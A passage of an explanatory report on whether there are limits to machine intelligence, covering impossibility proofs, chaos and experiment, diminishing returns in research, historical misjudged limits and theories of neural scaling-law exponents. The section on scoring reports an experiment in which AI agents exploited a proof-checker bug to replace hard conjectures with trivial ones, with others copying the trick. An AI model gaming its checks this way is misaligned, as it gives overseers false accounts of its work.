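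Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the step in the proof that uses examples from Perfect-vs-Chance in place of human behavior. Human behavior is highly structured, so a method that learns from it need not work on arbitrary data. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern a fast program could generate, which researchers have known in some form since the 1980s. It does not show that human behavior is among the patterns too hard to learn.

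Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing "human-like intelligence" with "classifying the photographs in ImageNet". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that ImageNet classification is intractable, although neural networks do it well. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Van Rooij and her colleagues stress that they allow only data a fast program could generate. But a fast program can generate scrambled outputs from a cryptographic function, which are hard to learn and which nobody has shown to resemble human behavior.

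One possible repair to the proof is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including a cryptographic one, so human behavior contains unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and would need pen and paper for such calculations. If the data included their written steps, learning would be easier. Leaving the steps out might make the problem hard, but also unnatural. A successful proof would have to define human-like behavior mathematically, and would probably also have to account for every learning method's built-in biases, which make some patterns easier to learn than others. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is feasible.

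The objection is decisive against the proof as it stands. Language models also cast doubt on its conclusion. Writing is a human behavior, and an untrained model predicting the next token of a text is choosing among some 32,000 possibilities. At its loss of 1.94, Chinchilla is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven. That is far better than chance, yet van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion implies that any system should fail to meet even their low standard on this task. They could reply that their theorem is about how the required computation grows as situations become more complex, and that predicting text is only one part of human behavior. But NP-hardness does not determine how complex situations must be before the computation becomes infeasible, so it cannot show that human level lies beyond that point.

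### Prediction and experiment

The world also limits what an intelligent system can know. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so forecasts improve only slowly as measurements get better, and more computing power cannot replace missing measurements. If an error doubles every two days, measurements ten times as accurate extend a forecast by less than a week, and another tenfold improvement adds the same again.

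Weather forecasting is already fairly close to this limit. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Fuqing Zhang and colleagues put the practical range of day-to-day forecasts at about ten days. They found that cutting the errors in the starting measurements to a tenth would add up to five days. A superintelligent forecaster would therefore be better than today's weather services, but it could not predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

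Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that general AI is mathematically impossible, because people and their surroundings are complex systems that no model can capture. Many of these systems are also non-ergodic, which means roughly that their past behavior is not a representative sample of what they may do later. They dismiss rising test scores partly because the questions may have leaked into the training data.

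Landgrebe and Smith's premise about prediction is reasonable, but people manage in the same unpredictable world without an accurate model of it. An AI system would need only to manage as well as people do. To rule out general AI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that people have some way of coping that a machine cannot have. Leaked questions are a problem for many tests, but they cannot explain AI systems' proofs of conjectures that were still open, since no solution existed to leak.

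Experiments set a more immediate limit, because many of them cannot run faster than the processes they study. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and six of those years go to trials in which doctors wait to see what happens to patients. A system that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years, making the project only 1.7 times faster. It could achieve more by choosing better drugs to test, running trials in parallel, or finding early signs that predict the final result. An accurate simulation could replace a trial, but researchers would first need to understand the body well enough to trust the simulation, and much of that understanding comes from experiments.

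### When ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad applies a similar concern to AI research in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He criticizes the idea that AI systems will improve themselves so quickly that they soon become vastly more intelligent than people. His main argument is that researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. According to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, keeping the density of computer chips doubling every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. He therefore thinks the claim that machine intelligence will undergo sustained, accelerating growth needs much stronger evidence than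 its proponents have given.

The usual reply is that better AI also increases the amount of research. Genewein and colleagues describe two trends racing against each other. Ideas get harder to find, but AI systems supply more and faster researchers. A simple model shows what decides the race. Let A be the level of a technology and R the research effort:

growth rate of A = constant × R / A^β

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do the research and their effective number grows in proportion to A, A's growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β). Growth then speeds up if β is less than 1 and slows down if β is greater than 1.

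Thorstad's best-known example supports his opponents. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density rose about 3 million-fold with 18 times the research effort, a β of about 0.2. Under this simple model, if chips could design better chips, progress would accelerate despite the diminishing returns. But Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of about 3 for the whole economy, at which progress would slow down. Nobody knows the right β for intelligence, and chip density is a poor proxy for intelligence. The model also treats researchers as the only input to research, but AI research needs experiments, which take time and computing power.

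Mathematics, where research does not have to wait for physical experiments, gives some evidence on the other side. OpenAI's October 2026 release contained results on 372 problems, some of which specialists had worked on for their whole careers. Clearly, new ideas in mathematics had not become too hard for an AI system to find. How long this pace can last is less certain, because AI systems, like human researchers, may solve the problems they find easiest first.

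Thorstad's argument is about the speed of progress and does not set an upper limit on intelligence. Even if he is right that growth will not be explosive, AI could pass human level and keep improving slowly.

### Which limits are close

A limit can be close to human level and still leave room for machines to exceed that level. People can't reliably solve NP-hard problems either, and a machine can schedule flights far better than any person without finding the best schedule every time. The limits of logic also leave this room, since no mathematician has a procedure that answers every question. The physical limits on computation are far above human level.

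The limits on prediction and experiment are the most likely to matter soon after AI reaches human level. Genewein and colleagues set a demanding standard for superintelligence. It should outperform tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years, and take perhaps a tenth of the time. In mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the work immediately, no known general limit prevents a system from meeting this standard. In medicine, a single trial might take longer than the one year the standard allows.

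Even there, Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that general limits alone are not enough to determine whether a superintelligence could cure aging or restore the preindustrial climate. That depends on how much measurement, experimentation and construction each task requires, which researchers would have to work out case by case.

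## How to tell a limit of a method from a limit of intelligence

The cost curves for deep learning come from measurements of one family of systems, but people often use them to draw a conclusion about all machines. They argue that large neural networks are becoming too expensive to improve, so machine intelligence will soon stop improving. Written out in full, the argument has a premise that usually goes unstated:

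1. Reaching a certain level of skill with large neural networks would cost more than anyone will pay.
2. No other method could reach that level for less.
3. Therefore no machine will reach that level.

Scaling laws and price projections can support the claim that deep learning has a limit. They are no evidence of a limit on machine intelligence, because nobody fitted them to other methods. Thompson and colleagues concluded only that the field would need a more efficient method.

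A weaker second premise would be enough for a forecast, for example that no cheaper method will be ready within ten years. That could well be true, but the conclusion would then cover only the next ten years of research and leave open what machines can eventually do.

### Methods that extend and methods that do not

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that whether human-level AI would lead to systems more intelligent than any person depends on how people build that AI. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems.

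Biological reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, because parents can't make their children more intelligent by getting better at conceiving them. Emulating a brain in software has a similar problem, since once the copy is accurate, making it more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning is different, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers thinks direct programming and artificial evolution are probably extendible too.

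His argument does not require every method to extend. A method that stops at human level could still help people find another that goes further. For instance, emulated brains running on fast computers could do AI research. Progress can therefore continue after one method stops, as long as some other method extends and people can reach it.

The definition does not mention a budget, and most of the dispute about deep learning is over what counts as "easily". Developers can extend deep learning by adding compute, but halving the reducible loss takes about 64 times as much, so a method can be extendible in principle and still be too expensive to extend.

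Anyone who claims that no method extends beyond human level would have to show either that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that people happen to be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers finds both implausible. It would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper bound. Human intelligence might be a local maximum, where every small change makes a system worse even though much better systems are possible. But designers, unlike evolution, can jump to a very different design without passing through the worse ones in between.

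He takes diminishing returns more seriously. Suppose AI systems design their own successors, and the gain in intelligence is 10 percent in one generation, 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain would never exceed about 21 percent. Progress by that method would level off even though more intelligent systems were possible.

### Four questions to ask about a limit

Four questions help to separate the two kinds of limit:

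1. Does the proof or fitted curve cover all learners, or only one class of them?
2. Does the limit move when someone changes the design?
3. Does any existing system do the same job for less?
4. Is the limit a floor or a price?

A fitted curve describes the systems that researchers measured and perhaps others like them, while a proof applies to everything that meets its assumptions, which may include every possible learner. But the task in the proof may be harder than the one people care about, as it was in van Rooij's argument about human-like AI. Genewein and colleagues give the example of chess, where provably perfect play would require searching so many positions that even a superintelligence could not do it. That hardly matters in practice, because programs can play extremely well with far less computation. To rule out a useful ability, a theorist would have to prove that good approximations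 are also infeasible, and theorists know much less about approximations than about exact solutions. For many problems, people may be able to learn how good an efficient approximation can be only by finding it and running it.

A more practical test is to change the design and see whether the limit moves. Switching to another kind of device would move the efficiency limit of conventional transistors, but not Landauer's limit. A limit that moves is good evidence that it belongs to the method, but one that has not moved yet is weaker evidence that it applies to every method, because all the designs people have tried may share the feature that causes it.

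One working system that does the same job with fewer resources is enough to refute a claimed general limit, whatever theory supports the claim. The comparison has to be fair, though. For example, the tiny networks that solve ARC puzzles with little compute cannot do most of what a language model can. The human brain is the obvious candidate for a system that needs fewer resources, but comparing its resource use with a computer's is difficult.

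A lower bound on error, such as the irreducible loss, holds at any budget, but the cost of reaching a given error rate can change. The projected cost of reaching 5 percent error on ImageNet fell from $100 billion to $1 billion in two years, so the original figure was not a fixed limit.

Showing that a limit is specific to one method is much easier than showing that it is general, because one counterexample is enough. To show that a limit is general, someone has to prove a bound that covers every learner on the task people care about, and that bound has to be close enough to present performance to matter.

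### Perceptrons and connected figures

A perceptron is an early kind of neural network, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. It decides whether a picture has some property by running many small tests on parts of the picture. It multiplies each result by a weight, adds the products, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Learning consists of adjusting the weights.

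In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) worked out mathematically what a perceptron can and cannot compute. It can tell whether a figure is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, using tests that each examine only three points. But it cannot tell whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, if each test covers only a small region.

Their proof uses a long figure in two pieces. Changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the original figure scores −1, so the perceptron correctly classifies it as disconnected. Each change alone must raise the score above 0, so say each adds 2. No test covers both ends, so both changes together must add 4. The perceptron then gives a score of 3 to a figure in two pieces and wrongly classifies it as connected.

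The theorem is correct, and no amount of training can overcome it. But it covers only perceptrons with this restriction, and Minsky and Papert wrote that there was "little to say about all perceptrons in general". Without restrictions on the tests, a perceptron could compute anything, but it would need an absurd amount of computation. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, detecting connectedness requires tests that each look at many hundreds of points, and the number of possible tests of that size is astronomical. An ordinary step-by-step program can detect connectedness on the same grid in some tens of thousands of steps. It starts at one black point, spreads to neighboring black points until it finds no more, and checks whether it has missed any.

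Minsky and Papert considered whether people were a counterexample to their doubts about general learning machines. They replied that brains and human culture start with a great deal of structure, and that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". This claim applies to all learners, and it holds up better than the theorem.

They were wrong about networks with several layers, in which later units work on the results of earlier ones. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, they reported an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and said that explaining or rejecting this judgment was an important research problem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls it the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology, which is harsh because they had presented it as a guess.

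Many readers were less careful. According to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of a university course text, the book became a focus for skepticism about neural networks in general, and funding declined for about 15 years, although there were other causes. In Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert later retold the story as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky were the huntsman sent to kill Snow White. Today's language models are neural networks with many layers.

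### The combinatorial explosion

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside AI, to assess the field. After two months of reading and discussion, he named the combinatorial explosion as one general cause of the field's disappointments in the *Lighthill Report* (1973). The number of ways to combine the items in a program's store of knowledge grows far faster than the store itself.

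A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. Looking four moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, means examining about 1.5 million sequences, and looking eight ahead means examining about 2 trillion. A computer 1,000 times as fast can look only about two moves further in the same time.

Lighthill found that the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs and that recognizing handwriting appeared "completely out of reach". Programs succeeded only when people had built in detailed knowledge of the subject. He reported that people who had studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect broad learning systems with a large knowledge base in the 20th century. That forecast was about right. He also declined to speculate beyond 2000, so critics who accuse him of declaring AI impossible are unfair.

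But he did call the explosion a "general obstacle" to systems that organize a large body of knowledge for themselves. The explosion is an obstacle to searching through every combination. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, objected to this part of the argument in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He pointed out that researchers had known about the explosion from the start, and that a heuristic was by definition a device for reducing it. A chess program with good heuristics ignores most of the 2 trillion sequences.

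Lighthill thought the intelligence in a heuristic belonged to the person who supplied it, because the machine added only speed and reliability. That was a fair description of the programs he saw. But Genewein and colleagues note that DeepMind's AlphaZero later trained itself to superhuman chess by repeatedly learning from its own searches. A machine could therefore produce its own heuristics, and the limit Lighthill described depended on how the programs were designed. By then, reading his report as describing a limit of machine intelligence in general had already harmed the British field. The report's online edition describes a "massive loss of confidence" that lasted almost a decade.

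McCarthy also argued that the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver, which supports the case for general limits. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. If he is right, some part of the resources a skill requires may be needed whatever the method, and researchers have to find out how large that part is.

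### The end of faster clocks

Computer chips had a limit that engineers could calculate. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed how to make transistors smaller and faster without making the chip hotter. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4. Its capacitance and voltage fall by that factor and its frequency rises by the same factor, so it uses half the power. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat from that area stays constant.

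Around 2005, chipmakers could no longer keep lowering the voltage as they shrank transistors, because transistors that run at very low voltages leak too much current when they are off. Without a lower voltage, halving a transistor's area leaves its power unchanged and doubles the heat per area. Clock speeds, which had risen for decades, stalled at around 4 gigahertz. The leakage occurs because a conventional transistor at room temperature needs at least 60 millivolts for each tenfold reduction in current. This physical limit applies only to switches that work this way.

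Computing kept getting cheaper after clock speeds stalled because chipmakers put more processors on each chip instead of making one processor faster. Nvidia's H100 runs at less than 2 gigahertz, about half the clock speed of the fastest Pentium 4 of 2004, but it performs roughly 65,000 times as many operations per second, at lower precision, using about six times the power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, a period that includes the stall. At that rate, it grows more than 3,000-fold in twenty years.

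The change of method helped some programs more than others. A program whose steps must run one after another gains little from extra processors, so such programs sped up much more slowly after Dennard scaling ended. Neural networks benefited more because most of their work is multiplications that can run at the same time.

### The opposite error

It is equally wrong to conclude that developers will soon have a better method just because one is possible. Someone has to find it first, and it has to be affordable.

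The historical delays were long. Minsky and Papert discussed multilayer networks in 1969, but these networks did not win decisively until 2012. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 24 years after Lighthill's report appeared. In his review of the report, McCarthy mentioned that he would lose a £250 bet if chess programs had not improved on amateur play by 1978, and he lost it. He was right that the combinatorial explosion was no barrier to machine chess, but he could not infer a date from that, and he admitted that he did not see how to set one.

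Computing recovered much faster from the stall in clock speeds, partly because companies were already selling highly parallel graphics chips for video games. An alternative that works on a small scale deserves far more weight in a forecast than one that merely could exist.

Chalmers argued that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it faster. But when he concluded that AI would arrive "before long", he meant within centuries. He also wrote that "every path to AI has proved surprisingly difficult to date", and that pioneers of new methods had repeatedly made optimistic predictions and been disappointed.

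A method may improve on deep learning in only one respect. AIXI, the ideal learner, makes excellent use of data, but Genewein and colleagues call even the algorithms that approximate it impractical. A learner that needed a thousandth of the data but a million times the computation per example would be scientifically interesting but commercially useless, because it would need a thousand times as much computation in total.

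A company or government planning for the next few years can therefore reasonably assume that the costs of the present method will apply, with some allowance for improvements. That assumption becomes less reliable the further ahead they plan.

### Where one paradigm ends

Whether deep learning has reached a limit also depends on what counts as deep learning. Genewein and colleagues describe the current paradigm as pretraining large transformers (the usual design for language models) on human data, training them further in several rounds, and then keeping their parameters fixed. They distinguish evolutions of this paradigm from shifts away from it.

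Evolutions are changes that many researchers are already pursuing with the largest models, such as longer memory, learning that continues after release, and better decisions in interactive settings. Genewein and colleagues think some of these will be necessary for human-level AI. A paradigm shift would be more drastic, such as a completely new architecture or a replacement for the current training procedure. Their examples include networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do, and analog hardware. They expect paradigm shifts mainly after researchers reach the limits of evolutions, and think these shifts are nearly impossible to predict.

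The boundary is not sharp. World models are discussed under both categories, and LeCun's version still uses large neural networks and gradient descent. The paradigm has also changed. Over the past year, the later stages of training have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. Someone who defined the method in 2020 as "pretraining on more text" could now say that it has run into limits, while someone who defined it as "large neural networks trained by gradient descent" could say that it is still improving. Both could be right, so anyone who announces the end of a paradigm should say which changes would count as leaving it.

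Genewein and colleagues also list seven bottlenecks that might slow progress beyond human level, along with the forces that might counter each. The table's last column is this report's own judgment of whether a replacement for today's neural networks would face the same problem.

| Bottleneck | Possible counters | Would it affect a different method? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good data | Synthetic data, simulation, learning from interaction, better data efficiency | Less, if the method needs less data |
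| Demand for money, chips and energy grows too fast | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, more construction | Depends on its costs |
| Neural networks are insufficient | Evolutions of the paradigm or a shift | No |
| Research gets harder | AI systems that make research more efficient | Probably |
| AI cannot form new concepts from raw data | Many AI systems working together, interactive learning | Less, if it learns from direct observation |
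| Nobody can score superhuman work reliably | AI systems that create tests and assist human judges | Probably |
| Deliberate slowdown | Economic, political and international competition | Yes |

The problem of forming new concepts is the most speculative. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model trained only on text from before Newton could arrive at general relativity without ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation. AI systems have since proved many new theorems, but these results don't settle whether AI can form new basic concepts, because a new proof doesn't always require one.

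Scoring may be the most general technical problem in the table. Any system that improves by raising a score will exploit errors in the scoring if it can, so a learner without a neural network would need equally reliable scoring. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, while some protested and tried to alert the organizers.

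If research gets harder, that would also affect any method, but by how much is uncertain. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money within about 15 months, matching the 18-fold increase in chip researchers. The artificial researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

### Which claims about scaling can fail

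Evidence can settle these disputes only if it is clear what would count against each claim. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis that more compute brings more intelligence.

The weak version is the scaling law for loss. It is easy to falsify, because the curve could flatten. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call it uninteresting, since people care about loss only if it is connected to what models can do.

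The strong version adds that new abilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no result could refute this claim, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. Supporters can count any ability a larger model gains as a success, and explain the lack of one by saying the model was too small.

The choice of measure can also create an apparent jump. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 50 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90 percent per digit it gets the whole answer right 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 90 percent of the time. The model has improved steadily at predicting digits, but its score on a test that gives credit only for complete answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite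 work by Schaeffer and colleagues, in which apparent jumps in the arithmetic of GPT models disappeared when the researchers gave partial credit.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers publicly register predictions of specific abilities in advance and use several kinds of measure. They also warn that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, which is why psychologists treat the scores as signs of a general ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the IQ scores that journalists have reported for language models meaningless because this pattern has not appeared in the models.

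A claim between the weak and strong versions can be both testable and important. For example, a developer could predict that a model of a given type, trained with ten times the compute, will score between 60 and 70 percent on a named set of unpublished software tasks, while a skeptic could predict less than 50 percent. The result would count against at least one of them, but a low score would be evidence only about models of that type.

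Skeptics and developers both need to make specific predictions. "Deep learning will hit a wall" is as hard to refute as "new abilities will emerge" unless it comes with a level of performance, a budget and a date. The claim that some undiscovered method would need less data or compute is harder still to test, because no failed attempt can rule it out. Its supporters can make it testable by naming a method and a task, and predicting how much less the method will need.

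## Whether the steep cost curve comes from the data or from the learner

Changing the design can also test whether the exponent of the scaling law comes from the data or the learner. The exponent matters more in the long run than the coefficient. With a compute exponent of 1/6, each further halving of the reducible loss takes 64 times as much compute, even if the coefficient improves. An exponent of 1/4 would reduce that to 16 times.

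Theorists have derived the curve's exponent both from the structure of the data and from the way today's networks work. If it comes from the structure of text, or of the world that text describes, every learner trained on text may face the same curve. A different design might escape the curve if the exponent comes from the networks.

### Common patterns first

Most theories attribute the steep cost curve to the data. In ordinary text, a few words occur constantly and many occur rarely. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, assume that the same is true of all the patterns a model can learn from text, which might include facts, phrases and rules of grammar. They rank these patterns from most to least common and assume that the frequency of the pattern at rank k is proportional to k^(−α), with α > 1.

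They also assume that the patterns are independent and that a model learns the common ones first. Training then moves a frontier down the ranking, with learned patterns above it and unlearned ones below. The reducible loss is the combined frequency of everything below the frontier:

reducible loss ∝ (rank of the frontier)^(−(α − 1))

A model can't learn a pattern that never appears in its training data, and D examples reach down to a rank of about D^(1/α). Putting the two together gives

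reducible loss ∝ D^(−(α − 1)/α)

If α is 1.5, the exponent is 1/3. Eight times as much data moves the frontier only four times as far down the ranking, which halves the loss. If α is 1.2, rare patterns make up more of the total, and halving the loss takes 64 times as much data.

The exponent stays the same if a learner has to see each pattern 100 times instead of once. Such a learner needs 100 times the data at every level of loss, which changes only the coefficient. In this theory, a learner with far better sample efficiency would need much less data to reach a given loss, but its curve would be just as steep.

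The idea has several predecessors. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) showed mathematically how power laws in a dataset can become power laws in the loss, and found that the loss levels off where the power law in the data ends. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models learn discrete units of knowledge whose frequencies follow a power law. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review for physicists, calls the structure of the data a leading explanation of scaling laws, but warns that the exponents are not necessarily universal properties of the data.

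The most doubtful assumption is that the patterns are independent. A learner that memorizes sums has to see each sum separately, while a learner that finds the rule for addition can add numbers it has never seen together. The two learners therefore have different patterns to learn from the same text, and possibly different values of α. Zou's team tested the formulas on 1,000 artificial tokens whose frequencies they chose. The tests confirm that the formulas hold under the assumptions, but provide no evidence that real text meets those assumptions.

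Even in this theory, the compute needed depends on how the model learns as well as on the data. Loss falls as a power of the number of training steps, with exponent (α − 1)/(αβ), where β measures how strongly training favors common patterns. Zou and colleagues derived a β of at least 2 for a simplified deep network and measured 2.03 in their experiments. With α at 1.5, halving the loss takes 64 times as many steps if β is 2, but would take eight times as many with a training method whose β is 1.

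### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, tried to calculate the data exponent from text itself. They needed to measure two exponents, r and s. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, in proportion to n^(−r). The uncertainty about the next token falls toward its minimum in proportion to n^(−s), where n is now the number of preceding tokens a reader has seen.

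A model can use a distant token only if its link to the next one is stronger than the random noise in the training data, and the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens. More text therefore lets the model make use of tokens further back, which gives

data exponent = s / (2r)

Suppose r is 1 and s is 0.3. Four times as much text halves the noise, so the model can use context twice as long. The reducible loss then falls by 19 percent, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.15.

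Liu and Gore predicted exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, so halving the reducible loss takes about 40 to 140 times as much text. Their predictions matched the loss curves of small models trained on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on Wikipedia articles.

The match is impressive because nobody had predicted such exponents from real text before. But the models were all transformers, so it provides little evidence about other learners. Cagnetta and colleagues also had to estimate s from the losses of trained transformers, because counting every long sequence of tokens directly is infeasible. They expect the formula to fail for shallow networks and for programs that only count short word sequences, since these learn too slowly from the context available to them. A learner could do better than the formula if it had prior knowledge of the language or chose its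 own examples, because it would not need a random sample large enough to distinguish each link from noise.

### Choosing the data

If the exponent depends on the data, developers may be able to improve it by choosing better data. Ben Sorscher and colleagues made this case in 2022 with data pruning, which removes the less useful examples from a training set. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that error can fall exponentially with the amount of data if the measure used for pruning is good enough. Each halving of the error then requires the same number of additional examples, rather than multiplying the total number required.

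Zou's theory suggests one way this could happen. Pruning that thins out the rarest patterns raises α, and an increase from 1.5 to 2 would raise the data exponent from 1/3 to 1/2, so that a halving would take four times the data instead of eight. However, the rare patterns would still occur in use, and removing them from the training set would not help the model handle them. Pruning also requires someone to collect and score the larger pool of examples first.

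Later comparisons of datasets for language models found useful but smaller gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large 2024 study that reported a tenfold saving in compute for its own carefully filtered web text. Most older web datasets in that study were within a factor of three of one another. These figures are savings at particular scales, from 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, so they do not show whether filtering changes the exponent. If filtering gave language models anything like exponential returns, though, the differences between datasets should have been much larger.

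### An explanation in the network

A model's loss can follow a power law even when its training data has no explicit power law. Cagnetta and colleagues note that *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found this in models trained on random walks through networks of points.

Liu and Gore trace the exponents to the way transformers work. The last step of a language model is the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. To give the correct token a probability near 1, the model has to raise that token's score far above the others. As the model becomes more confident, gradient descent makes smaller adjustments, so progress slows.

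Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, work this out for a network with a single softmax layer. Let w be the overall size of the layer's parameters, which determines how confident its answers are. When w is large, the network is already nearly certain about most examples. Only those close to the boundary between two answers still add to the loss, and their share is proportional to 1/w. The loss is therefore proportional to 1/w, and its slope, which drives further growth in w, is proportional to 1/w². This gives

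growth rate of w ∝ 1/w², so w ∝ time^(1/3) and loss ∝ time^(−1/3)

Halving the loss means doubling w, which takes eight times as long in total. The calculation does not use the frequencies of words or skills.

Liu and Gore also describe two effects of network size. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the network's width. The network stores more concepts than the list has numbers, so the concepts interfere with one another, and doubling the width halves the resulting error. The layers make similar small corrections, and the errors in those corrections partly average out. Doubling the number of layers halves the error from this source too.

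Doubling both width and depth multiplies the number of parameters by eight, so the exponent for parameters is also 1/3. If a model sees each token once, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, and the exponent for compute is 1/6. When compute is divided optimally between width, depth and training time, half of the reducible loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth.

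Liu and Gore checked these exponents against three families of language models: Pythia (eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters), the experiments behind Chinchilla, and Farseer (a large set of runs from 2025). The table gives the results when they fitted the exponents rather than fixing them in advance.

| Models | Training time or data | Width | Depth | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
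| Theory | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.31 to 0.37 | – | – | – |
| Chinchilla | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.97 | – |
| Farseer | 0.35 | – | – | 0.30 |

The agreement is good, though not perfect. Chinchilla's width exponent is about two standard errors below the prediction, and Farseer's parameter exponent is about three below. Liu and Gore left out 80 of Farseer's 404 data points and 10 of Chinchilla's 245 because, they argued, those models had trained too little to reach the predicted curve. Excluding them is reasonable for a theory of late training, but it makes agreement easier to obtain.

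A good fit does not distinguish between the two kinds of theory, because Zou's formula also gives a data exponent of 1/3 when α is 1.5. Changing the data while keeping the learner the same is more informative. When Lee's team gave their single-layer network inputs with a power-law structure, the exponent remained 1/3, although the network sometimes needed more data to reach it. This supports the softmax explanation, but a single-layer network is much simpler than a language model.

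Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right at different stages. Early in training, the model's predictions are spread over many tokens and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become sharp and the softmax determines the exponent. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds the one-third law only in an intermediate stage of training. However, a limit set by the amount of text should hold at every stage. Chinchilla's exponent of about 1/3 is therefore hard to reconcile with Cagnetta's theory, unless Chinchilla's varied training text has different statistics from Wikipedia and short stories.

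Physicists say that systems with the same exponents but different details belong to one "universality class". Liu and Gore think today's transformers form such a class and that classes with better exponents may exist. Leaving the present class would take more than a new output layer, because *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds that the softmax functions inside attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use, produce the same one-third power. In this theory the exponent comes from the learner, but most changes that developers usually make would affect only the coefficients.

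### Seven optimizers and five

One such change is to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter adjustments. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient directly. Adam, long the standard choice for language models, rescales the adjustment for each parameter, and the newer Muon rescales the adjustments for whole blocks of parameters together. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether the choice of optimizer affects the exponent.

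*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) compared five optimizers on random-feature models, networks in which only the last layer learns. On data structured roughly like natural language, the loss scaled as the number of parameters to the power −0.118 under plain gradient descent and −0.314 under the strongest optimizer. Halving the loss therefore took about 360 times as many parameters with gradient descent, but only about nine times as many with the strongest optimizer. A stand-in for the Muon optimizer did almost as well.

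Part of this difference may come from unfinished training. Gradient descent ran for only 2,000 steps, while the strongest optimizer solved the problem directly. Given enough steps, gradient descent might have approached the same solution. Ramani and Jain also cite a study of real language models in which Muon's saving over a version of Adam shrank from about 1.4-fold in small models to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. If Muon had improved the exponent, its saving should have grown with model size.

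Lee's team trained their single softmax layer with seven optimizers, including SGD, Adam and Muon. They split the loss into a part caused by too little confidence and a part caused by answers that pointed in slightly the wrong direction. Under SGD, both parts fell as a power of the number of steps, with an exponent of about 1/3. Under Adam, the confidence part fell faster, with an exponent of 0.48, and the direction part fell much more slowly, with an exponent of 0.08.

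Once they had tuned each optimizer for each amount of data, however, the best achievable loss fell with about the 1/3 power of the data for all seven. Their theory explains this with a trade-off:

2 × (confidence exponent) + (direction exponent) = 1

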